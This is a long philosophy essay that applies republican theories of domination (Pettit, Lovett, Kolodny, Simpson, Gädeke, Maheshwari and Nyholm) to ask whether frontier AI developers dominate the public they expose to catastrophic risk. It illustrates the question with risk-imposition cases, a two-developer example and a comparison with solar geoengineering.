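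Pettit's two accounts differ on the third arrangement only if a ministry can be relied on to serve people who have no influence over it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats his later wording as a clarification. Even in 1997, he thought that only public discussion in which people speak for themselves could show whether power was arbitrary. A ministry that never hears from the tenants may not know their interests, and the tenants have no way to make it keep caring about them.

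Pettit's emphasis on control also has a problem. One voter among millions hardly controls her government. If we say instead that she has a fair share of control, we need a view about what is fair, but Pettit wants to identify domination without relying on such moral judgements. Lovett avoids this problem because observers can check whether rules are public and enforced without first deciding whether the rules are just.

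The disagreement matters for companies that write their own rules. A company could satisfy Lovett by publishing rules that someone else reliably enforced, even if it had written them all. Pettit's later account would require it to give the people affected some control over its power.

### Private power, state power and degrees of domination

Republicans use the Latin words *dominium* for domination by private parties and *imperium* for domination by the state. A husband, an employer or a corporation can hold *dominium*. If frontier developers dominate the public, their power is also *dominium*, although a government that took over their decisions could hold *imperium*.

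Law is the main remedy for private domination. It can forbid certain acts, let victims sue, and protect people in weak positions, such as workers and consumers. But a state strong enough to enforce such laws could also dominate its citizens. Pettit therefore argues that citizens must share control over the state on equal terms, through elections, courts, public protest and constitutional limits.

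He offers a rough test for each kind of domination. People are safe enough from private domination if they can look one another in the eye without good reason to feel fear or show deference because of someone's power to interfere. They are safe enough from public domination if those who lose a political decision have reason to put it down to tough luck. If the government decides to build a prison next to someone's house, for example, she should be able to believe that a fair system would have made the same decision even if the officials had borne her no ill will.

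Both tests allow for some inequality, because domination comes in degrees. Power over someone can last a few minutes, like a mugger's over his victim, or may last a lifetime, like that of a husband whom the law favours. It also varies in how easily it can be used and in what it can do. Threatening a small penalty is less serious than removing an option. Pettit is most concerned with power over basic liberties, the choices people need to live well in their society, such as speaking their minds, moving house or changing jobs. A friend who can always take the last seat in a café has some power over you, but not enough to give you reason to fear him.

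Philosophers also describe republican freedom in terms of how robust a person's options are. An option is robust if it would stay open even if other people's wishes or other circumstances changed. The kindly master's slave can go for a walk today, but he could not if his master decided to forbid it. A free person could go whatever her neighbour thought.

List and Valentini (2016), in *Freedom as independence*, accept this requirement of robustness but not the rest of the republican view. They define freedom as the robust absence of constraints, whether or not the constraints are arbitrary. On their view, even a just law that citizens control makes people less free, although it may be well worth having. Pettit would say that such a law need not make anyone unfree. Both views count the slave as unfree even if his master is kind.

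### Kolodny's challenge

The philosopher Niko Kolodny thinks republicans have misunderstood their own examples. In *The Pecking Order* (2023), he argues that people object to slavery and caste because they make one person inferior to another. He believes this objection is best expressed as a claim against standing beneath another person in a social hierarchy. Pettit replied at length in his 2026 paper, which he presented at New York University in September.

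As Pettit describes it, Kolodny's idea of subordination is broader than domination in some ways and narrower in others. A person can be subordinate because someone has power over her, because others have more influence than she does over third parties, or because others get more respect than she does for no good reason. But she is subordinate only if the stronger party uses or endorses the power, or if she submits to it, for instance by feeling afraid or grateful. The inequality is also less objectionable if it is brief, limited or easy to escape.

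Kolodny criticises republicans for worrying about what might happen in some other possible world instead of what happens in this one. He also argues, drawing partly on Thomas Simpson, that if the possibility of interference were enough for domination, everyone would be dominated all the time, since other people could always band together against them.

Pettit replies that Kolodny conflates two kinds of possibility. Someone may already be able to interfere with you, as a master can with a slave, or someone may one day acquire that power, as strangers would if they formed a gang. In Pettit's view, only the master dominates anyone now, because he already has the power to interfere, even when he doesn't use it. The strangers would dominate you only once they had formed a gang, though the risk that they will is worth worrying about in proportion to its likelihood.

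This is a good answer to the charge that republicans worry only about imaginary dangers. It is less clear how organised a group must be before it has a power of its own. Pettit says that hostile customers in a café can dominate someone who walks in if each knows the others would back him up. So a group can dominate without officers or rules, and in practice it may be hard to tell a group that has this power from one that is about to get it.

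Pettit also draws on Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, in which law and custom give Torvald power over his wife, Nora. Pettit argues that if subordination were the only problem, Torvald could solve it without any change in the law, by being entirely well disposed towards her and regretting his power. But on the republican view, Nora would still be living by his permission.

This argument understates what it would take to end subordination. By Pettit's own summary, subordination arises if Torvald uses his power or endorses it, or if Nora submits to it. Both of them would therefore have to change. If Nora remains afraid of him or grateful for his restraint, his goodwill has not made her his equal, and her defiance would not end her subordination while he went on using his power. But Pettit is right that a sufficient change in their attitudes could end subordination without any change in the law,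 and that this would not end domination.

The two ideals also apply differently to organisations. Kolodny thinks it is a kind of category mistake to say that an individual is inferior to a collective body, though she may be inferior to the people who make its decisions. He also thinks that subordination arises only in genuine relationships, so his complaint is awkward for bystanders to bring against an AI company they have never dealt with. The complaint about domination avoids this difficulty, because a corporation can have power over someone who has never met anyone who works there.

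### Digital domination

Several writers have used republican theory to criticise technology companies. In *Digital Domination*, Aytac studies social media companies and the citizens who use their platforms. These companies decide which posts to remove and which to show widely, so they can interfere with people's ability to criticise the powerful. In 2020, for example, Twitter suspended the account of Lawyers for Civil Rights, a Boston non-profit, after it posted in support of Black Lives Matter. Users can leave, but they then lose access to places where much of political life now happens.

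Aytac calls this "quasi-public" domination, because a private company holds the power but the power affects people in their role as citizens. He therefore disagrees with Pettit, who classifies domination by who holds the power. The label is useful for companies whose decisions shape how a democracy works. But it does not determine how to control them, and Aytac gives social movements and user-run alternatives a role alongside state regulation.

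Two of Aytac's replies to the companies' defenders would apply well beyond social media. Defenders may say that the platforms have given people far more ways to communicate. Aytac compares this to a loan, which gives a borrower new options but can also leave her in the lender's power. Defenders may also point to bodies such as Facebook's Oversight Board, which can overturn the company's decisions about what to remove. Aytac answers that the board's existence and operation still depend on the goodwill of corporate executives. This reply applies Pettit's demand for an external check to a body that the company itself created.

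*Making Sense of Digital Domination* (Maas, 2024) examines AI systems in healthcare, finance, courts and government, and the citizens subject to their decisions. Some of these citizens are in a weaker position than a social media user. A patient, for example, does not usually choose the software that helps decide on her treatment. Many critics want such systems to be explainable. Maas agrees that this is necessary for accountability but thinks it is not enough, since a dictator who explained when and why he would interfere with his subjects would still be a dictator. She also doubts that inviting the public to help design AI systems is enough, because developers can ignore participants' views unless the law gives participants a way to have them taken into account.

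Hamilton examines the algorithms behind digital advertising and social media. He describes a man who shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window so that advertisements will not give away the surprise. The algorithm has changed the man's behaviour without showing him a ring. This may not be domination in Pettit's sense, since the advertiser may not intend to make the man's choices worse. Hamilton's political example is stronger. Platforms give their executives, and outsiders who exploit the platforms, the means to influence elections, and he thinks national governments struggle to hold multinational companies to account for this.

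Algorithms might also reduce domination. Hamilton discusses an argument by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram that automated government could leave officials less discretion, and that an algorithm cannot dominate anyone because it has no will of its own. Sparks and Jayaram accept that the people behind the algorithm can still dominate others. A bank that uses one to decide on loans, for instance, must let citizens influence and challenge its decisions.

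Aytac and Hamilton write mainly about platforms and their users, although their points about elections apply to everyone in a democracy. Maas writes about people whom an AI system helps to judge or serve. The choice at stake in most of these cases, such as whether to post something or apply for a loan, is fairly easy to identify. None of the three examines a company's power to expose outsiders to a catastrophe, which it could have without making a decision about any particular outsider.

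## When imposing a risk on people dominates them

Republican theorists usually illustrate domination with a master, employer or landlord who can tell particular people what to do. Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022) argue in *Dominating Risk Impositions* that a company that exposes strangers to danger may dominate them without giving them orders, because it decides how safe they are and they have no check on its decision.

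### A street test and an infected office

In 2018 Waymo, Google's self-driving car business, was testing taxis on the streets of Chandler, Arizona. Some residents threw rocks at the cars, slashed their tyres and waved guns. One car had nearly hit the ten-year-old son of a Mr O'Polka, whose wife complained, "They didn't ask us if we wanted to be part of their beta test."

In March 2020 cleaners at Amazon's offices in San Francisco complained that their contractors had not warned them before sending them into rooms that people with coronavirus had used. Amazon's technical and financial staff had received full information and protection. Ms Carrion, a cleaner at Citigroup who had a similar experience, said she would not have gone to work if she had known.

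Neither the O'Polkas nor Ms Carrion was physically harmed. Philosophers call a risk that never turns into harm a pure risk, and it is hard to explain what is wrong with imposing one. Maheshwari and Nyholm compare the company to a master because it decides, without proper checks, what other people can safely do, and those people can't avoid, resist or contest its decision. Exposing people to danger in this way is a dominating risk imposition.

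On this account, people can also object to risks that no one has yet imposed. Ms Carrion asked who guaranteed her safety. She was worried about her next shift as well as her last one, and her employers could do as they liked on both.

### Four rival explanations

Other philosophers had already tried to explain why pure risks wrong people, mostly by discussing two invented cases. In one, a drunk driver speeds past people using the road carefully. In the other, a friend plays Russian roulette on you while you sleep, but the gun doesn't go off and you never find out.

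Aaron James says that people have a basic interest in avoiding risks they do not control. You may put a gun to your own head, but your friend may not do it for you. Maheshwari and Nyholm agree, but think he says too little about the friend's control over you. People can lack control over a risk without anyone dominating them, as when an asteroid is heading towards them.

Rahul Kumar's explanation is that other people are entitled to expect drivers to keep the risk they create within acceptable limits, and the driver breaks that expectation. Kumar also says the driver takes other people's lives in his hands, but does not explain what is wrong with that. His account would therefore give little basis for objecting to a frontier developer that stayed within limits everyone could reasonably accept, even if the developer had chosen those limits itself and could change them.

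John Oberdiek argues that people who impose risks claim an authority over others' lives that they do not have, and that they narrow others' choices much as if they had laid death traps in their way. The objection to his first point is that Ms Carrion's employers actually had power over her, rather than merely presuming to have it, and that a developer that may lawfully release a dangerous model has such power too.

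Maria Paola Ferretti drops the idea of authority and argues that a risk wrongs people by reducing their options. This may be true of many risks, but it misses the case of a cleaner whose employer has protected her so far and could stop tomorrow. She has lost no options yet, but she keeps them only as long as her employer allows.

Maheshwari and Nyholm offer their account as an addition to these four, which seems right, because the drunk driver's recklessness is wrong whatever one thinks about power. The domination account is most useful for criticizing someone careful, who has so far imposed very little risk but is free to impose a great deal.

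### Power, dependency and arbitrariness

Impositions of risk that dominate people share three features: dependency, arbitrariness and a difference in power. All three are partly present in the relationship between a frontier AI developer and the public it puts at risk.

Ms Carrion could not expose her contractors to a virus without risking her job, whereas they could expose her with little consequence for themselves. Similarly, a developer can endanger a stranger who can do nothing comparable in return. The developer's executives would probably die with everyone else in the worst disasters, which makes them more like the drunk driver than like an employer who stays at home. But Maheshwari and Nyholm argue that even two drunk drivers dominate each other when each puts the other's life at risk. The executives, unlike the stranger, also chose the danger they are in. A more serious difficulty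 is that the public, acting through a state, can close a company down. The developer therefore has more power than any one person, but it has more power than the public as a whole only while the state does nothing.

Dependency is partly a matter of how hard it is to leave. A swimmer depends on her coach not to push her too hard, but she can find another coach. The exposed public cannot leave at all, so by this measure its dependency is extreme. It is less dependent than Ms Carrion was, however, if we measure how much a person's safety depends on one party's conduct. Her chance of catching the virus at work depended heavily on what her contractors did, while a stranger's safety depends on many things, and any one developer controls only part of the danger from AI.

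Ms Carrion's employers already had power over her, so a critic could say that the real wrong was the existing relationship and that the virus was only another instance of it. Maheshwari and Nyholm reply that power over her health increased the domination and extended it into a new part of her life. The public's case is simpler, because someone who has never dealt with an AI company has no earlier domination for the risk to increase. If the company dominates her, its power over her safety must be enough by itself to create the relationship, as it would have to be for the O'Polkas.

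Maheshwari and Nyholm follow Pettit in calling power arbitrary when the people subject to it do not control it, so that its holder can use it at will and with impunity. Self-driving car companies moved their tests from states such as California to Arizona, where the safety rules were looser, and no law required anyone to consult the residents. Arizona's officials approved the tests but did not give the residents a say either. A company can therefore have a government's permission and still hold arbitrary power over the people it endangers.

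A developer that writes its own safety framework can largely act at will, though it is less clear that it can act with impunity. After a moderate disaster it could expect lawsuits, lost customers and new laws, but after the worst disasters there might be no one left to penalise it. Executives' fear of dying gives them a strong reason to be careful, but it isn't a check in the republican sense, because they decide how much weight to give it and an overconfident executive will give it very little.

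One common sign of domination is almost entirely missing when AI companies put the public at risk. People at risk may have to please those who endanger them or take burdensome precautions, as the slave of a kindly master learns to manage his moods. The office cleaners kept working in dangerous conditions for fear of losing their jobs. But members of the public can't improve their chances of surviving an AI disaster by pleasing the company responsible, which doesn't know who they are. This doesn't make them free, but it does make it less natural to compare the company to a master.

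### Whether a small chance of harm interferes with choice

Domination is a power to interfere with someone's choices, so the account works only if imposing a risk counts as interference. Maheshwari and Nyholm say that Waymo replaced Mr O'Polka's option of walking safely in his neighbourhood with a riskier one, and that Ms Carrion's employers hid from her what her options really were. They are clearly right about Ms Carrion, who would have stayed at home had she known. Mr O'Polka's case is less clear. No street is perfectly safe, and if every increase in danger replaces an option, then a neighbour who buys a second car also interferes with him.

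A global catastrophe is a harder case still. Someone who hears that a street is dangerous can take another, but she can't avoid a disaster that would kill her wherever she was. A 1 in 10,000 chance of such a disaster makes all her options slightly worse and gives her no reason to prefer one to another, so she will probably spend the day as she would have otherwise. We could still say, with Oberdiek, that there is now a death trap on every path, but that description fits her poorly if her plans haven't changed.

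A better answer is that the developer takes away the choice about the risk itself. Mrs O'Polka said that no one had asked her, not that the cars had spoiled her walks. This answer still has to meet Pettit's condition that the victim would otherwise be in a position to make the choice. The public as a whole could decide how much risk AI companies may impose on everyone, but no individual was ever in a position to do so, just as no single resident could decide which cars might use the roads of Chandler.

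So the most defensible claim is that a developer makes a decision that belongs to the public jointly. On this view, each person is entitled to a share in the decision but not to a veto. A veto would let one frightened or stubborn person stop something everybody else wanted, which would give her a good deal of power over them.

Pettit's definition also requires interference to be more or less intentional, and no developer intends a disaster. Maheshwari and Nyholm avoid this problem by also counting negligent and reckless exposure. This stretches Pettit's idea, but not very far when a company has studied a danger, described it in public and gone ahead. Such a company knowingly exposes people to the danger, even if it hopes that no one will be hurt.

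### One release and the power to make the next

Maheshwari and Nyholm think a person can dominate others by imposing a risk on them just once, as when a terrorist puts a group's lives at risk. But they accept that some single episodes are too minor to count as domination and only leave people vulnerable to it later.

Suppose a company publishes one powerful model for anyone to download, and then shuts down. While it is deciding whether to publish, it has power over other people's safety. After it shuts down, it has no power over anyone, so people harmed by the release can complain that the company was reckless but not that it still dominates them. A company that expects to release a new model every few months keeps its power, because however safe its latest release is, people still depend on what it decides about the next one.

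Lazar's *Micro-domination* (2021) shows why it can be a mistake to judge such decisions one at a time. In his example, a factory manager decides every week whether to give a worker the most repetitive job on the production line. Doing that job for a week will cause her no lasting harm, but doing it for a career will. An inspector who checked the manager's powers one by one for any that could cause serious injury would find nothing wrong.

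The risks from a series of AI models can also add up. If each release carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster, few people will think any particular release worth fighting over, but the chance that at least one of fifty releases leads to disaster is about 1 in 200. An inspector who looked only at single releases would miss this cumulative risk, just as one who looked only at single weeks would miss the cumulative harm in Lazar's factory. The two cases differ in that each week of repetitive work does a little damage, whereas each release will almost certainly do no damage of this kind but might do an enormous amount.

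Lazar also doubts that victims can be relied on to object, since people seldom contest a decision that seems trivial by itself. He thinks making institutions more democratic would work better than waiting for complaints. His doubt is fairly strong in the case of the exposed public, because most of them will never hear about most releases.

### Driving, frisbee and large benefits

Anyone who throws a frisbee in a park puts passers-by at slight risk without asking them, and drivers endanger one another every day. If the O'Polkas have been dominated, it seems the passers-by have too. Maheshwari and Nyholm reply that these activities may involve an element of domination. This counts against the activities, but other considerations, such as the benefits of letting people drive, often outweigh it. Maheshwari and Nyholm think the benefits did not outweigh it in Chandler or in the infected offices.

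Critics of AI companies should be wary of this reply. If benefits can outweigh domination, a developer will say that its own do, because it can promise new medicines and faster science, which are worth much more than a game of frisbee. Maheshwari and Nyholm give no method for weighing benefits against domination. They say only that Mr O'Polka's possible gains from self-driving cars do not seem to outweigh his complaint. Yet self-driving cars might eventually save many lives, so the size of the benefit can't be what makes frisbee acceptable and the tests in Chandler unacceptable. Earlier in the same paper, they say that a risk which creates a dominating relationship is likely to be impermissible whatever its benefits, which is difficult to reconcile with the view that benefits can outweigh domination.

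A better defence of driving is that drivers have little unchecked power over pedestrians. Drivers need licences, must keep to speed limits and can go to prison if they kill someone recklessly. Most people use the roads in some way, and voters can change the rules. A frisbee player may have more discretion, but can do little worse than bruise someone.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only if it is part of a social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Maheshwari and Nyholm would add that the system must not involve domination. A developer that pointed to large benefits would then have met only half of the test. The benefits may well justify taking the risk, but they do not establish that the developer should be the one to decide. A developer that relies on them estimates both the benefits and the dangers itself, then acts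 on its own comparison. Even if that comparison is correct, no one outside the company has had a chance to check it.

Sharing the profits would not solve this either. Ferretti suggests compensating people with new options, but Maheshwari and Nyholm point out that someone can accept compensation and remain under the same power. If Ms Carrion's employers had paid her more but kept the right to send her into infected rooms, the extra money would not have made her any safer.

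The appeal to large benefits is strongest when people would die waiting for a check on the company. If a new model could end a deadly epidemic this month and the legislature needed a year to set up a regulator, it would be hard to defend making the sick wait. But this justifies going ahead only until the regulator exists, and it gives the company no reason to oppose creating one.

### Two developers

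A hypothetical example shows the difference between how dangerous a company is and how much unchecked power it has. Each year, Developer A runs a 1 in 1,000 risk of causing a disaster that would kill a million people, which is the highest risk the law allows. Developer B runs a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of an equally deadly disaster under its own policy, but it is free to raise that risk to 1 in 100 tomorrow without asking anyone.

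| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk now | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Expected deaths a year now | 1,000 | 100 |
| Highest yearly risk it may run | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Expected deaths a year at that level | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Who can change the limit | The legislature | Developer B |

B's expected deaths (the chance of the disaster multiplied by the number it would kill) are currently a tenth of A's. A does better on non-domination, as long as the people at risk have a real share of control over the legislature. If A's lobbyists wrote the law and can rewrite it, A loses most of this advantage.

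Part of the conflict disappears once the calculation allows for the chance that B will change its policy. If *p* is the probability that B runs the higher risk in a given year, its overall risk for that year is:

(1 − *p*) × 1/10,000 + *p* × 1/100

This equals A's risk of 1 in 1,000 when *p* is 1/11, or about 9 per cent. Anyone who thinks B is more likely than that to raise its risk should prefer A on grounds of safety alone. If the probability is lower, B has the lower expected harm, but non-domination is still a reason to prefer A. Republicans would prefer A even if B's directors were so conscientious that *p* was practically zero.

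A defender of B should say that choosing A means accepting 900 more expected deaths a year. The dead have no options, so someone who cares about freedom has to care about those deaths too. He should not say that B's good record makes people free of its power. His best argument is that freedom from domination is one good among several, and that it is not worth 900 lives a year.

A defender of A can say that people who find its risk too high can campaign for a lower cap, while those who live under B can only hope that its directors don't change their minds. She should not claim that A is safer, but she can question the figures. The example assumes that everyone knows how dangerous each company is, but in practice the figure of 1 in 10,000 would probably come from B itself.

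Both of them should welcome a law that capped the risk at 1 in 10,000. The republican view doesn't require people to live with more danger, and people face the choice between A and B only where the law is too lax or too slow. Most people in that situation would probably choose to live under B for now and demand a stricter law, because the difference in expected deaths is so large. That seems reasonable, as long as they don't mistake being safer for being free. If B's risk were only slightly lower than A's, the case for choosing A would be much stronger.

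### People who are not yet born

A parent who smokes in a small flat puts their children at risk, and the scientist who announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of two baby girls put them at risk of cancer. Maheshwari and Nyholm accept that domination does not obviously explain what is wrong in either case, because Pettit meant his account for relations between adults. They conclude that imposing risks can be wrong for different reasons in different cases.

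Future people are a harder case because, although they will eventually be adults and can suffer from what a company does now, they cannot contest it. Katz (2019), in *Neorepublicanism and the Domination of Posterity*, examined whether people alive today dominate later generations by changing the climate. He distinguished an "outcome" from a "relational" conception of domination and found that both can coherently cover people whose lives will never overlap with ours. But this requires defining domination, and deciding what matters morally, differently from Pettit and Lovett.

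The standard theory runs into trouble with people not yet born. The slave of a kindly master depends on what his master will decide tomorrow, whereas someone born in 2200 will live with the results of decisions by today's chief executives, who will by then be dead and unable to change their minds. *Power and future people's freedom* makes the related objection that being hurt by climate change is not the same as being subject to an earlier generation's power to interfere. No arrangement can give unborn people the control that Pettit's later account requires, because they can't dismiss a spokesman who represents them badly.

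With AI the gap in time may be short. A child born next year will grow up alongside the companies now training models, and if they still have unchecked power over her safety when she is an adult, they will dominate her in the ordinary sense. The theory is less useful for distant generations, who can complain that someone harmed them but can less easily claim that they live at anyone's mercy.

Extinction limits the argument further. If no one is ever born after an AI disaster, there are no future people whose freedom the company has taken away. Some philosophers think the loss of all those generations would be the worst thing about extinction. They may be right, but non-domination does not explain why.

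### Solar geoengineering

The closest earlier use of this argument is in the philosopher Patrick Taylor Smith's work on solar geoengineering. Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight back into space, most likely by spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere. It would not remove the greenhouse gases, so the planet could warm very quickly if the spraying stopped.

In a 2012 chapter, Smith argued that a generation that relied mainly on this technique, instead of cutting its emissions, would increase its domination of later generations. Those generations would have to continue the spraying and put up with its side effects, or stop and face abrupt warming. Svoboda notes in a review of *Engineering the Climate*, the collection containing the chapter, that for Smith this would be domination even if later people had a decent standard of living, because that standard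 would depend on how an earlier generation happened to use its power. Smith allowed that limited, temporary use might be justified if people could be reasonably confident it would not become permanent.

As with frontier AI, a few people could do the spraying and everyone would have to live with the results. Smith (2021), in *Who May Geoengineer*, says it might be cheap enough for a large company or a rich foundation to pay for. He also argues that powerful states are restrained on climate policy only by themselves and one another, while weak states have no court or election in which to hold them to account.

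But interference is easier to identify in Smith's case, because those who spray the particles intend to change the climate other people live in, whereas an AI developer hopes the disaster it risks will never happen. AI is also less certain to trap later generations in the way Smith describes. A company can stop training models without causing anything like abrupt warming, although it cannot recall a model that other people have already downloaded.

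Smith thinks it also matters who imposes the risk. He imagines an island country, Oceania, that sprays particles to save itself from the rising sea, knowing that this may disrupt the rainfall that people in Africa and Asia depend on. He does not regard this as self-defence, because some of the emissions that threaten Oceania come from people escaping severe poverty, and the spraying would shift the danger onto others who have done nothing wrong. But he argues that Oceania may have a special permission to act, because it would be staging a kind of revolution against a global order that dominates it. Rich countries that caused the problem would find it much harder to justify imposing the same risk.

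A frontier developer cannot use Oceania's justification, since it is not a vulnerable country that more powerful ones dominate. It might instead say that it acts on other people's behalf, as Anthropic suggests when it gives its purpose as the benefit of humanity. Smith's *Who May Geoengineer II* considers when a company could legitimately act for others. The countries with the best claim to use geoengineering usually lack the means, so they might delegate the work. Smith asks whether the Marshall Islands could really control a company such as SpaceX, and suggests safeguards such as paying in stages and regular independent audits. He also thinks delegation to a private company is unlikely to be legitimate unless the countries own part of whatever body does the work. Even without these safeguards, the islanders would have chosen the company and told it what they wanted. The people a frontier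 developer puts at risk have not chosen it to act for them, and have given it no instructions that they could hold it to.

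## Who holds the power when several companies compete

A frontier developer can answer the charge of domination by arguing that if it stopped training models tomorrow, its rivals would soon build the same systems, so the public's safety does not depend on what this one company decides. Unlike a slave, who can name his master, someone who fears an AI disaster cannot say which company has that power over her.

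Part of this reply is easy to answer because domination comes in degrees, so a company that controls only some of the danger may still dominate the public to some extent. It is harder to say what it means to have a power at all when the result also depends on what other people do.

### Three masters

In *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, Simpson (2017) imagines a slave with three masters. No master is strong enough to interfere with him alone, but any two together are. In the case he calls Nearly Coordinated Masters, one master is ready to interfere, and the other two are kind and refuse to join her. Simpson says the two kind masters plainly dominate the slave, because the interference would go ahead if either changed her mind. He says the hostile master does not dominate the slave, because nothing she can do alone would lead to interference.

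In Non-Coordinating Masters, all three masters are kind, so no single change of mind would hurt the slave. Simpson thinks they still dominate him, because he has reason to stay on their good side and only their goodwill protects him, which Pettit does not accept as a check. Simpson compares him to a Dalit, a member of the group at the bottom of India's caste system, who draws water from a village well where every villager has sincerely given up caste prejudice. The Dalit no longer worries about an attack, but the villagers could still attack him together, and only their convictions stop them.

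Simpson takes the "Can Do" test from Niko Kolodny, who suggested it without endorsing it. On this test, B has power over A if B would succeed in interfering with A, supposing that B wanted to and everyone else's will stayed the same. In the first case each kind master passes, because the hostile master is already willing to help her. In the second case nobody passes. Holding other people's wills fixed is what allows the law to protect anyone. If the police are willing to stop a burglar, he does not have you in his power, because we may not imagine them changing their minds.

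### One release or several

If a single release is enough to cause a disaster, Developer A could cause one by choosing to publish a sufficiently dangerous model, even if its rivals kept their cautious policies. A therefore has power over the public's safety, and by the same reasoning so does each of its rivals. Competition increases the number of developers the public depends on, just as a tenant with two landlords, either of whom may evict her, needs the goodwill of both.

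Developer A may object that a rival is about to publish an equally dangerous model. If the rival will do so regardless, A's decision makes no difference to whether the disaster happens. Simpson says the test picks out agents whose will is decisive, which seems to help A. But "decisive" should not mean that the victim would otherwise be safe. On that reading, two muggers who both intend to shoot the same man would each deprive the other of power over the victim, which would be a strange thing to say. Developer A can no longer protect the public by holding back, but it can still do the harm.

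Now suppose that the harm takes several companies. Perhaps the world could contain one dangerous model, because careful developers' systems would find and repair the damage, but not two. If all three developers are careful, none of them passes the test. If A is set on releasing a dangerous model, B and C pass and A does not, exactly as in Simpson's first case. The two careful companies then dominate the public, which seems perverse, but the test measures power rather than guilt, and A's recklessness would make everyone's safety depend on B and C.

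Both situations are realistic. The break-in at Hugging Face involved the agents of only one company, but the danger that developers will all shorten their testing to keep up with one another arises only when several companies compete.

### Simpson's dilemma

Under the Can Do test, careful companies do not dominate anyone if they could cause a disaster only by acting together. Simpson uses Pettit's own theory to argue that the test is too lenient. Pettit holds that citizens keep the state from dominating them by being ready to resist it, with revolution as a last resort. No citizen can carry out a revolution alone, so under the Can Do test nobody has the power to check the state, unless so many others are already resisting that one more person would be enough to succeed.

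Simpson concludes that people can hold a power jointly without being an organisation. He borrows Pettit's example of holidaymakers on a beach who form a human chain to rescue a swimmer. Before the chain exists, none of them can save him alone, but the right answer to "Can we save him?" is yes. Simpson therefore adds a "Can Do Together" test. A group passes if its members would succeed in interfering if they all wanted to do so by coordinating and everyone else's will stayed fixed, as the three kind masters would.

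This leaves republicans with a dilemma. If people who merely might coordinate have no power, citizens cannot control the state, and the state dominates them. If such people do have power, citizens can also use it against any one of their fellow citizens, and so dominate her. Either way nobody is free, not even kings and presidents. This would be true even in a society of saints, because only their consciences would stop them from using their power against others.

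Simpson considers several replies. Pettit could insist that a dominator must be a single person or organisation, but Simpson sees no reason why a group's power to attack you should matter less. Pettit could say that each citizen has an equal influence on what the people do together, but a gang member with equal influence may still be unable to stop the others from attacking him. Social norms might protect people without anyone deciding to protect them, but disapproval alone does not prevent murder, and stronger penalties depend on someone choosing to impose them. Or Pettit could admit that groups dominate us and call it a minor problem. Simpson, writing in an Indian city still marked by anti-Muslim riots, answers that this seems plausible mainly to people who live in stable, prosperous places and rarely see a crowd act together.

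He concludes that people can be free even when others have power over them, as long as those others are virtuous enough not to use it. If he is right, a frontier developer can offer its good character as a defence, and the republican critique loses its distinctive claim that this defence fails.

### Teams that could and teams that might

Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, agree with Simpson that self-restraint does not remove domination, and that domination would be inescapable if every group that might coordinate already had the power to interfere. But they deny that every such group has this power, because having a power is different from being able to acquire it. Pettit uses the same distinction against Kolodny.

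Lovett and Pettit give the example of a woman who jogs through a park every evening. Any two of her neighbours could overpower her, though neither could do it alone. Even if two of them wanted to, they could not do it unless each knew what the other wanted, each knew that the other knew, and both could see a way to do it, such as an obvious time and place. In a healthy society, it is risky even to ask. Lovett and Pettit call such people a potential team. A capable team already meets the conditions of awareness and strategy, so its members could act if they wished to.

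On this view, citizens can have the ability to resist their government without being able to attack one another at will. People in a working democracy know that others will support a protest against an unconstitutional act, and civic groups are ready to organise it. The same habits lead people to oppose anyone who tries to raise a mob.

Ingham and Lovett (2019), in *Republican Freedom, Popular Control, and Collective Action*, reach a similar result using game theory. They say that a group is able to do something only if its members would coordinate to do it if each cared enough about the aim. They also suggest when a law is a sufficient constraint, using the example of a neighbour who could hold a woman captive in her house. Anyone who did this would face a long prison sentence, so only a deranged person would do it, and we can reasonably ignore the mere possibility that the neighbour is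 deranged.

These answers are good for strangers in a park but weaker for small groups. Lovett and Pettit admit that three masters might become a capable team so easily that the slave has reason to fear them. They say he fears only the likelihood of future domination, but that distinction might not comfort him much.

Frontier developers are also a small group. An executive who proposed a conspiracy against the public would have the same difficulty as the jogger's neighbours, but competition can endanger people without one. Each company shortens its tests because it expects the others to. An executive doesn't have to be deranged to release a model early when a rival is about to take her customers and no law would punish her, so by Ingham and Lovett's standard we cannot ignore the possibility that she will.

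Lovett and Pettit use "multitude" for people who together produce a result without coordinating, like shoppers whose separate purchases raise a price. Their definition of domination covers individuals and suitably organised groups, and a multitude is neither. So several uncoordinated companies could together create a serious danger without any company, or team of companies, dominating the public by creating it.

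### Competition as a structure

Theories of structural domination might fill this gap. Gädeke (2020), in *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, considers a man with a gun in a park. Pettit counts him as a dominator, but Gädeke thinks whether he dominates anyone depends on the society. Where the police and courts punish mugging, he is a dangerous criminal who dominates nobody. In a society that tolerates men mugging women, he dominates the women he has noticed, because he can rely on getting away with it. He does not dominate the men in the park, even though he could overpower them too.

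Gädeke calls this interpersonal domination. It depends on people she calls peripheral agents, such as police officers who look away and neighbours who repeat the usual excuses. She also describes systemic domination, which women in such a society suffer even when no particular man has power over them, because the society's norms deny them equal standing. Pettit disagrees, because he thinks structures make domination easier but do not themselves dominate. On his view, a woman who avoided all dealings with men would be at risk of domination but not dominated.

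Republicans can also answer Simpson with Gädeke's account, on which strangers who could gang up on you do not dominate you unless social arrangements would let them get away with it. Icardi (2025), in *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination*, uses the same point to defend republicanism against Kolodny. Gädeke's account also explains why the Dalit seems free once caste norms have lost their force. Simpson could still reply that those norms consisted largely of the villagers' attitudes, so the Dalit's freedom depends on their attitudes now.

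A frontier developer's power is largely structural in Gädeke's sense. Where no law forbids it, the developer can openly release a dangerous model, while investors pay for the release and the state limits shareholders' liability if it goes wrong. Systemic domination fits less well, because sexist norms mark women as inferior, whereas competition between AI companies endangers everyone, including the executives' own children. The public lacks a say, but this is a weaker denial of standing than the one Gädeke describes.

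Vrousalis, in *The Capitalist Cage*, agrees that domination can be structural but insists that agents do the dominating. In his example, a man finds a woman in a pit and demands an extortionate price to pull her out. The domination is only interpersonal if anyone might have fallen in, but it is structural if a third party has been pushing women, and only women, into pits. Vrousalis calls the third party a regulator, which may be a person, a role or a norm. The man demanding the price is still the dominator, just as prison guards dominate prisoners even though the prison constrains what the guards do.

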